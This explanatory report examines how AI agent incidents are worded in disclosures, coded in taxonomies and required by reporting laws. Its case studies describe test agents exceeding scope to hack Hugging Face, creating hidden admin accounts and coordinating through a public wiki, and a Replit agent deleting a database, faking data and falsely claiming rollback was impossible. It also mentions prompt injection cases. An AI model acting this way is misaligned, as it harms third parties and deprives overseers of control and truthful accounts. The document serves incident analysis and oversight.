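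For affected organisations, the outcome usually matters more than the motive. OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face and placed some of it in public repositories there. Data taken to pass a test can be as exposed as data taken to sell, so the clean-up is necessary even when a disclosure describes a harmless motive. Permission matters to these organisations because it determines whom they can hold responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so they depended on Anthropic's description to know what to look for.

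Some security engineers would say that intent hardly matters to them. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures, such as isolating code and using short-lived credentials, whether the operator is a human or a model. This is sound advice for defenders, but it is less useful to the people who train the model, who need to know whether it misunderstood its limits or understood and ignored them. Clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding but would probably do little to stop a model from ignoring limits it understands.

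A regulator who receives only a summary can easily put an event in the wrong category. An AI-generated entry on the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the access to a "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments. Anyone counting malfunctions from such entries would treat Opus 4.7's decision to continue as a network fault.

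Most members of the public want to know whether the product they use could do the same thing, and calling a model "rogue" does not help them judge that. Knowing that the models ran without the safeguards in public products would be useful, but only if the developer has tested those safeguards in similar situations.

### Reasons for looser wording

Early in an investigation, a company may not know enough to be precise. Fortune reported that on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not answer journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. Such uncertainty is a good reason to leave out the agents' motives, but it doesn't justify implying one with a loaded word. Hugging Face handled this well when it wrote that it did not know which model was involved, but less well when it called an unidentified system an attacker, which suggests a motive.

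Precise wording can also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Wijk and colleagues neither quoted nor paraphrased one passage of an agent's reasoning because they were not sure enough what it meant. A writer who is unsure can either omit the claim or state the doubt. Using a vague word instead is a mistake, because readers will give it whatever meaning seems most likely to them.

Security is a good reason to withhold names and technical details, especially before the affected companies have repaired their systems. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, and planned to release only one transcript at first to protect them. But security rarely justifies being vague about what kind of incident occurred. If a company wrote "The agent got past a control that we have since repaired", readers would learn that a barrier existed and failed, and the sentence would give an attacker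 almost no help.

The case for redacting information to protect intellectual property is similar but weaker, because the company alone decides what counts as secret. Readers would need the redacted context on the main model's training to judge that model's propensities. But Wijk and colleagues marked the removal in the text, so readers can see where information is missing. This is much less misleading than wording that hid the omission.

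Legal exposure probably affects wording more than anything else. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. Much of that law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so a company's lawyers have reason to avoid "intentional" and "knowing". OpenAI worked with outside counsel throughout its response. A company can reasonably refuse to draw legal conclusions about itself, and may have to withhold some facts during a dispute. But being vague about whose intent is at issue does not obviously protect it. "The agents recognised that they lacked permission, and no employee approved the attack" is better for the company than a word that leaves both points unclear.

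The remaining argument is that too much candour will discourage disclosure. Wijk and colleagues had this in mind as they drafted their report, since METR depends on good relations with developers. The fear is reasonable while disclosure is voluntary. It justifies a fair tone, credit for cooperation and a chance for the company to correct errors before publication, and it could justify omitting embarrassing details that don't affect the conclusions. It doesn't justify undefined terms, which can also hurt the company when journalists replace them with "rogue". Precise wording can be misreported too. Fortune wrote "broke out" even though Anthropic had described an open path, but anyone who read Anthropic's post could see the mistake.

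### One sentence rewritten

In its shorter August post, OpenAI writes that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The sentence continues with a list of those actions, but "misaligned" does not tell a reader how many agents were involved, what they had permission to do or whether they knew they had exceeded it. "Goals" is also ambiguous, because the agents were trying to pass the test, while OpenAI's goal was to measure their skill. A more precise version could read:

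"Roughly 700 agents, each working on one run of a hacking test, took part in an attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. We had switched off the safeguards used in our public products, and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in an assigned target, and neither we nor Hugging Face had authorised the attack. The agents ran code on 41 production machines, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. We estimated the number of agents from an AI-assisted review of transcripts. We are confident that many of them recognised the attack as out of scope, because they wrote that it was, but we are less certain why they joined it."

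Every fact in this version comes from the two reports published on August 26, so none of the reasons for secrecy ruled it out. It doesn't include a rate because OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched.

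## How incident taxonomies record behaviour

An incident taxonomy is a set of fields with defined values that turns the prose of a disclosure or news story into codes people can search, count and compare. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, for example, describes the Replit case of July 2025 in one paragraph. Besides deleting the live database, the coding agent produced fabricated test results and fake data and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery. The entry also has codes, including "AI" for the entity that caused the event and "unintentional" for intent. With these codes, a researcher can find similar events without reading more than a thousand summaries. But no code covers the fake data or the false claim, so a search by code for agents that misreported their own actions would miss this case.

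### Harm, cause and mechanism

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three taxonomies, from CSET, MIT's AI Risk Repository and a project called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). The contributors remain responsible for their taxonomies.

CSET's taxonomy classifies harm. Annotators record AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event (harm that has happened) or a harm issue (potential harm) that they can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. They separate tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as unequal treatment of a protected group. They also record whether the event was a test, who ran it, and whether conditions were controlled or operational. The Hugging Face intrusion would be hard to code because it began as a developer's test in what should have been controlled conditions and ended on another company's production machines.

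MIT contributes two taxonomies. One sorts events into seven risk domains, such as privacy and security, with more than 20 subdomains. The other classifies causes by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after it or other). The intent code depends on whether the outcome "is presented as" expected or unexpected in the pursuit of a goal, so loaded wording in a disclosure can affect it. The definition also doesn't specify whose expectation counts, which leaves the July incident unclear because the agents expected to get into Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's staff didn't expect them to.

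GMF also classifies causes, in more technical detail. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes three linked lists: the system's goal (such as translation), the methods used to build it (such as a transformer neural network) and the technical causes of its failure (such as biased training data). News reports usually reveal the goal but rarely the cause. Annotators therefore use earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely methods and then the likely causes. This is a sensible way to work with limited evidence, but a wrong label on an early incident can influence the labels of later ones.

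Other schemes classify how an agent failed. OWASP, a software security non-profit, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its categories include goal hijack, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents. The Agent Incident Registry assigns the codes for these categories to its records and adds fields of its own.

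### How the registry builds a record

Kumar and colleagues drew the registry's 487 records from 602 candidates, which they found in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, news reports and court records. Each record needs at least one supporting page that the team retrieved and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event. The team quarantines another 52 leads that lack this support and excludes them from the statistics. The rule prevents invented or untraceable entries, but they acknowledge that a quotation only proves that a source made a claim. They rate 457 records as high-confidence, and the other 30 rely on secondary reports.

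The registry has separate fields for who acted, how the event became public and whether a real party suffered harm.

| Who acted | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| Someone else, with the AI as target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person, relying on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Nobody; the source only elicited a response | 2 | 0 |

A single "AI incident" label would mix these groups. It would also mix 202 field attacks and safety failures, 179 of which caused harm, with 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, five of which caused harm. Because of those five, a taxonomy needs separate fields for how a case became public and what harm it caused. One of the five was a research demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

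It is often unclear who acted. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records as having debatable agency. Leaving these out lowers the share of agent-caused events with realised harm only from 33% to 32%. Reassigning all of them in whichever direction changes the share most gives a range of 27% to 42%. Across that range, most agent-caused events still involve no realised harm, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

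The registry has much less evidence about safeguards. The sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information on how controls performed, and the level of tool access is unknown for all 487. The Agent Incident Registry's website lists guardrail presence and outcome among the fields "coded on every record". That can be literally true if "unknown" counts as a code, but a reader could easily expect far more information than the registry has.

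Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic because the second reviewer could see the first coder's labels. The review covered every record and can catch mistakes and omissions, but a reviewer who sees "semi-autonomous" may accept it without considering which label they would have chosen. For 175 of the 451 records within OWASP's scope, software assigned all the OWASP codes using rules.

The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. This is a conflict of interest in collecting and coding incidents, because the employer benefits if agents look dangerous. The separate field for realised harm helps counter exaggeration by showing that only 184 of the 487 records involve actual harm. But the employer's interest could still affect which sources the team searches and how it settles doubtful cases. A correction process independent of the employer was planned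 but not running when the team froze the data in September 2026.

The registry is probably most useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But 92 of the registry's records are safety failures that involved no attacker. A developer who tested only with InjecAgent would have no test resembling the Replit deletion.

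### The Replit deletion in each taxonomy

The database has only MIT's codes for this case, and software assigned them. In the table, "published" codes come from the database or from Kumar and colleagues, and "inferred" codes come from applying each taxonomy's definitions to the reported facts. The deleted database belonged to SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs.

| Taxonomy | Field | Code | Basis |
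|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | AI harm | Yes; SaaStr lost data through the agent's commands | Inferred |
| CSET | Autonomy | Level 1 or 2 | Inferred |
| GMF | Goal | Writing software (known) | Inferred |
| GMF | Method | Large language model (known) | Inferred |
| GMF | Failure cause | Instructions forgotten or disregarded (potential) | Inferred |
| MIT | Subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | Published |
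| MIT | Entity, timing, intent | AI, post-deployment, unintentional | Published |
| Registry | Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Published |
| Registry | Realised harm | Yes | Published |
| Registry | Who acted | The agent | Inferred |
| Registry | How it became public | Safety failure | Inferred |
| OWASP codes | Mechanism | Rogue agent; perhaps also tool misuse | Inferred |

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder had told the agent not to change any code without permission. If the agent lost track of that instruction, MIT's subdomain, "lack of capability", is fair. If it still had the instruction and went ahead, the MIT classification omits the most important fact about its conduct. GMF can at least mark the cause as uncertain, while the MIT classification has no such qualifier.

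CSET's autonomy code depends on whether the founder was watching and could have stopped the agent in time. Which OWASP codes apply depends on what counts as permission. Kumar and colleagues reserve tool misuse for agents that stay within their "granted privileges" and use the rogue-agent code for those that act outside their authorised scope. The agent had technical access to delete the database, so both codes could apply. If the user's instructions also define its privileges, only the rogue-agent code fits.

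Catalogues can differ even on the extent of the harm an incident caused. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database also reports significant data loss, but it reports that the agent incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible, which makes it doubtful that the loss was permanent.

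### Fields for the four kinds of persistence

Persistence can mean sustained effort within a run, a foothold that survives interruptions, carry-over between runs, or recurrence in runs that share no information. The published field descriptions offer few ways to record any of these.

| Taxonomy | Sustained effort | Foothold | Carry-over | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | None | None | None | None |
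| GMF | Only if an annotator adds a tag | Only if an annotator adds a tag | Only if an annotator adds a tag | Only if an annotator adds a tag |
| MIT | None | None | None | None |
| OWASP codes | None | Partial: identity and privilege abuse | Partial: cascading failures, memory poisoning | None |
| Registry's own fields | Partial: whether the agent bypassed a guardrail | None | Partial: memory store or multi-agent system as the affected surface | None |

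The partial matches leave out details that separate one meaning from another. An agent that gets past a guardrail on its first attempt has the same bypass status as one that takes an hour to do it. The code for identity and privilege abuse covers both an agent that uses a stolen password once and one that creates a hidden account so that it can return.

GMF would be the easiest taxonomy to extend, because its annotators can create new tags. However, its failure tags are meant for technical causes, and "tried 40 times after a refusal" describes behaviour whose cause may be unknown. Annotators might also create different tags for the same behaviour.

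OWASP's category for cascading failures comes closest to covering behaviour that carries over between sessions. Kumar and colleagues assign it when a fault "propagates beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet", so it applies only if what carries over is a fault. In July, one agent gave another a file of findings, and the second used it to direct hundreds more agents. The findings were accurate, but the behaviour they supported was unauthorised, so an annotator could reasonably treat its spread as a cascading failure. The neighbouring codes fit less well. Memory poisoning requires corrupted information, and the code for insecure communication between agents requires somebody to forge, intercept or alter a message. The agents in July mostly sent each other genuine messages through a channel that should not have existed.

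The cascading-failures code still combines situations that need different fixes. If a corrupted file causes trouble in Monday's session and again in Tuesday's, deleting the file may solve the problem. If an agent sends bad instructions to 500 others running at the same time, the developer needs to isolate them. Recurrence doesn't belong under this code, because a model that makes the same mistake in 50 unconnected sessions has a tendency to make it, and nothing has spread between them. An annotator who sees only that the trouble appeared "across sessions" could easily choose the wrong explanation.

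The AI Incident Database has a feature outside its taxonomies that comes closer to recording recurrence. Editors can group a "variant", an event with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first reported case. A list of variants would show that a problem came back, but not how many runs were free of it or whether the affected runs had shared information.

The AI Incident Database records carry-over in the Hugging Face intrusion only in prose. In the notes to *Incident 1604*, the editor explains that the agents coordinated through infrastructure they had created. The entry has no taxonomy codes, so a researcher who filtered incidents by code would miss the best-documented example of agents working together.

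### Agreement between annotators

Codes are useful for comparison only if different people would assign the same ones. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, measured this in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Two team members independently coded the incidents, and the researchers compared their answers for a random sample of 150 before the two resolved their differences. For categories they used Krippendorff's alpha,

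*α* = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>,

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Coders' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat everything that depends on failure modes as provisional. Coders also flagged cases where serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed. Their agreement on these flags was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. If each coder flagged half of the incidents, this kappa would mean they disagreed on 21 in every 100.

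The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, a distinction that requires judging intent. Intent will probably be harder to judge in agent incidents, because the developer, the user and the agent may each have had a different aim.

In a smaller test, reported in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five incidents with a proposed taxonomy of AI security incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number of different tags they used. If two coders choose five tags each and have four in common, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The average isn't comparable with the alpha of 0.73, because the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Newer models may well do better, but a database that uses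 one to tag incidents should still publish a comparison with human coders.

The three coders in that test disagreed most about the harm fields, and two of them had much less experience of classifying harm than the third. Better guidance could reduce such disagreement. CSET added specific questions about the setting of each incident partly to make its annotators more consistent. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the questions reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

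GMF annotators mark a label "known" when they are nearly certain it applies and "potential" when it is more likely than usual to apply. This distinction stops a guess about a system's internals from looking like an established fact, though two annotators can still be confidently wrong in the same way. In the first 41 incidents, 49% of labels were known and 51% potential, so a researcher who counts only the known ones will get more reliable data but lose about half of it. Annotators also link each label to a passage in a report and can explain their reasoning, so a later reader can check it.

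### Empty fields and selective publication

Most entries in the AI Incident Database have few taxonomy codes. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all entries have core details such as a title, a date and the parties involved, but that the taxonomy fields are optional and inconsistently filled in. The database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. CSET had coded nearly 300 of them, or roughly 22%, before it stopped in 2024.

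The annotation workload is also growing. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026. CSET's method of using two independent annotators per incident would have required 296 sets of codes for those three months, before any peer review. This is a strong practical reason to let software assign codes, as happened with the Replit case.

Two entries in the OECD's monitor conflict on whether an intrusion at Hugging Face caused harm. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the intrusion as harm that had occurred, because the system's malfunction "directly led to a cyberattack". Ten days later, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covered the intrusion together with related cases. Its generated summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, another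 technology company, but the rationale below the summary reads "no direct harm has occurred yet". Someone counting realised harms from these entries could include or omit the intrusion, depending on which one they read.

Even complete and accurate codes describe only the incidents that somebody chose to publish. In the Agent Incident Registry, a single independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. None of those 75 involves realised harm, and removing them raises the share with harm from 24% to 31%. The share can therefore change with what one site publishes, even if agents are no more dangerous. Controls that work are also seldom reported, so the registry cannot be used to calculate how often controls succeed.

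*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reasonably argues that public databases are still useful. So much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a lower bound for most types of harm. This argument works for totals but not for percentages, which are skewed when some kinds of incident, such as fatal car crashes, are more likely to be reported than others.

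### One shared taxonomy or several

With a single taxonomy, databases could pool their records and train annotators once. Agarwal and Nene proposed a schema for this purpose that takes fields from existing repositories and adds causes, severity and separate types of harm. The databases would also need common definitions, because pooling columns that use the same word for different things would produce meaningless data. For example, CSET uses "autonomy" for how independently a system operates, while Jiao and colleagues use it for a type of harm to a child. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as "autonomy" because he lost his liberty.

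Sidhu and colleagues think several taxonomies may be useful because their users have different questions. A regulator may want to know who was harmed, while an engineer needs to know the mechanism. They contrast taxonomies with legal definitions, which create obligations and must eventually be reconciled. They also warn that a taxonomy based on the technology of its time can become outdated. One designed before transformers, the type of network behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising it would keep it relevant but make old and new records harder to compare.

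The second position is more convincing, because harm and cause are separate facts and no single list can represent both. But using several taxonomies only works if people can connect them. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets sensible conditions: definitions clear enough to settle disputes, no substantial duplication, and ideally a way to map each taxonomy to the others. It also requires an open licence, but Enkrypt AI, which owns the Agent Incident Registry, currently reserves all rights and promises an open licence later.

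Mapping also requires formats that software can read. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, found that many risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. They single out the AI Vulnerability Database for publishing a formal data schema. A formal schema makes data easier to exchange, but categories with different definitions still aren't equivalent.

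A practical arrangement would be a short list of shared factual fields, with separate taxonomies of harm, cause and mechanism built on top. For behaviour over time, the shared fields could hold the facts that a precise disclosure would give instead of "persistent", such as the number of attempts after the first block. Each field would need an "unknown" option. An editor could fill in much of this for the Hugging Face intrusion from the August reports, at least for individual agents. For the Replit deletion, an editor relying on the public accounts would have to mark most of it "unknown". That is more useful than omitting the fields, because readers can see which questions nobody has answered.

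## What reporting laws and standards require a report to say

A law can require a developer to report how often an agent tried an action, whereas a database editor who doesn't know can only enter "unknown". So far, lawmakers have mostly set deadlines and required a general description of the event, so developers choose their own words for how the system behaved.

| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Limit for the first report |
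|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | Awareness of the serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Awareness; a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause can be enough | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code |
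| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Large developer, to the state | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

### Article 73 and its draft guidance

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the provider must report immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident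 that also harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

Few companies have to do any of this yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened a consultation on the draft, gave August 2026 as the starting date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

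The guidance also appears to be unfinished. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and no final text seems to have followed. The Commission did finish its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules on July 20, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act- Final Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50*. The details of the Article 73 draft are therefore likely to change.

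The Commission's reporting form has fields for the start, end and detection dates, and for the product's EU database number, serial or batch number and software version. It also has two open questions: "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form doesn't define its dates. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the end date could be July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access; July 20, when OpenAI removed the administrator accounts the agents had created on its systems; or July 25, when OpenAI shut down the research model.

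Neither the Act nor the draft's chapter of definitions provides terms for describing behaviour. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, refers to "varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't set out any levels. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. Its examples include "unexpected system behaviour", which would cover almost anything an agent does wrong.

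The Act's clause on fundamental rights does not require an infringement to be serious. The draft narrows the clause to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". On that reading, exposing the personal data of a few people would probably not be reportable.

Article 73 also has a rule on preserving evidence, which could matter more for agents than any field on the form. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists changes to log files and the loss of data needed for an investigation as things to consider. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it replaced Artifactory on July 6. Article 73 did not apply, and restoring a broken service is normal, but a similar rule for internal incidents would have given OpenAI a reason to save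 a copy first.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, including the large models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

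The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, replaces "without undue delay" with numbers of days. On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a reporting template to go with it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the limits:

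- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits agent incidents because the first account often needs correcting, as OpenAI's did in July.

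The Code comes closer than the other laws to requiring an account of behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes its third draft, which called for "the chain of events" that led to the incident, as far as the developer could reconstruct it, and an analysis of the root causes. At that stage, the EU had not explained how to carry out the analysis or what evidence to use. Two developers could both comply while describing the same run very differently, with one listing every failed attempt and the other only the attempt that succeeded.

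OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the intrusion reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. In a second case, which began earlier, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board between May 11 and July 2. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. They know the number of edits only because the researchers could study the wiki. If the agents had used a similar board on a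 private server, outsiders would know only what OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI handled a third case, an incident called "RubyGems", differently. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*) that the company had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The missing report doesn't establish a breach, though the headline implies one, because according to the article the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

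These uncertainties may soon matter more. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act may be hard to apply to the July intrusion because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

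### California and New York

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute lists four items for the Office's reporting system: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

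A developer could satisfy the third item with a paragraph that says only that its model is "highly persistent". The second item may produce more detail. To explain why an event qualifies under the clause on deception, for example, the developer has to say what the model did to deceive it and which control this undermined. But the explanation only has to show that the event meets the legal definition, so it need not include how many times the model tried or how many other runs did not show the behaviour.

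New York's amended RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred.

New York's limit is much shorter than California's, but its report may arrive later because a company may need time to make the determination. Suppose a developer discovers an event on August 1 and decides on August 20 that it qualifies. If California's deadline runs from discovery, its report is due on August 16, while New York's is due on August 23. If the developer instead decides within two days, New York's report is due first.

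### The OECD framework and the ETSI specification

The voluntary standards set no deadlines. They are meant to put reports from many sources into the same format. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, turned these criteria into a data format in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). Anyone who knows about an incident can use the format, including users and people affected.

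The ETSI format has 30 fields, and eight are required. The grouping below is by what each field mainly records.

| Purpose | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Identify or transport the report | Format version, title, submitter, link to supporting material | Date of first occurrence, country, product, developer |
| Record harm | Severity, type of harm | Quantity of harm, affected parties, human rights, AI principles, critical infrastructure |
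| Record setting and cause | System's relationship to the incident | Industry, business function, breadth of deployment, usage rights, wrongful use, link to training data, link to model |
| Describe behaviour | Free description | System's tasks, autonomy level, involvement of several systems, steps to reproduce |
| Record the response and anything else | None | Action taken, additional information |

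Five of the 30 fields describe behaviour, and the only required one is a free-text box. A careful reporter could use it to record the number of attempts and any account the agent left behind. But software couldn't easily compare these descriptions across reports, and making reports comparable is the main reason for having a common format.

The autonomy field has four levels, from a system that only supports a person to one that acts with a "human-out-of-the-loop". It records the highest level associated with the system, so it would misdescribe many agent incidents. If a coding agent can run without approval, the correct entry is the highest level even when the user approved every command. The Agent Incident Registry's rule would be more informative here because it codes the authority exercised in the event.

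The "Intentionality" field concerns how people used the AI system, and it corresponds to the OECD's criterion on use in an unintended or wrongful way. A reporter who saw only the field's name could easily enter a guess about the agent's intentions instead.

The specification also has mistakes. Its list of severity levels repeats "incident" where the OECD has "disaster", so a reporter has to type in the worst level by hand. The machine-readable version gives the field for steps to reproduce the description of a different field, "any actions taken in response to the AI incident". As printed, that version also lacks several commas and closing quotation marks, so a program would reject it.

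Steps to reproduce are the closest thing to a measure of recurrence in either standard. They would let someone else repeat the test, but the reporter doesn't have to say how often the behaviour reappeared across repeats. Neither standard has a field for the date an incident was detected, so a reader couldn't use these records to check whether a company met a legal deadline.

### Proposals for agent incidents

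*AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, by Dixon and Frase of CSET (2025), calls for mandatory reports of near misses as well as incidents. It proposes that reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the affected people and organisations, and the surrounding context. Sidhu and colleagues note that the paper's treatment of harm includes how often it occurs and whether it can be remedied. Frequency of harm is different from the number of attempts, however, since an agent that tries 40 passwords and fails each time may have caused no harm.

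Ezell and colleagues start from what an investigator needs to know. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data or a system prompt; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or excessive access to tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an instruction. They use "cognitive" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour and don't assume a human-like mind. They then list the evidence that could show which of these causes applied, and say which evidence belongs in the report and which in the developer's archive.

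| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version | All inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and version, public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Training and evaluation details, and a log of changes |
| Tools | What each tool allows and what it gives access to | What the agent tried to do with it, the errors it met, how it gained access, and the tool's state before and after |

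With this evidence, investigators could answer most questions about persistence even if the report had no field called "persistence". They could use timestamped logs to measure the time between the first block and the last attempt. From the record of how the agent gained access, they could tell whether it used a password supplied by the user or an account it had made for itself, and they could check the state of the tool afterwards to see whether that account still existed. With the exact model and settings, they could also rerun the task many times to estimate how often the behaviour recurs.

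Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's assistant. The public record shows that the assistant's safeguards failed to stop a malicious instruction, but not whether the assistant missed that the instruction was malicious or recognised it and obeyed anyway. The logs and the assistant's written reasoning could help answer that.

Keeping so much data is expensive, and it is intrusive because an agent's logs may include a user's private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation or when an agent does riskier work. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for no storage, which might make an incident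 involving one of them impossible to reconstruct.

Sidhu and colleagues' template is simpler to fill in. A reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and each date as known, estimated or unknown. The template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. The main description should say what the system "did or failed to do", without causal explanations. Under that rule, a reporter could write "the agents searched for solutions online" but not "the agents looked to cheat". Reporters can cover autonomy in an optional description of how the developer or customer had set up the system. The template has no overall severity rating, but it has fields for the types of harm, the number of people affected and the economic damage.

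In their monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues also recommend logs in which any unauthorised change can be detected. The falsified transcripts from the July intrusion are a good reason to keep such logs.

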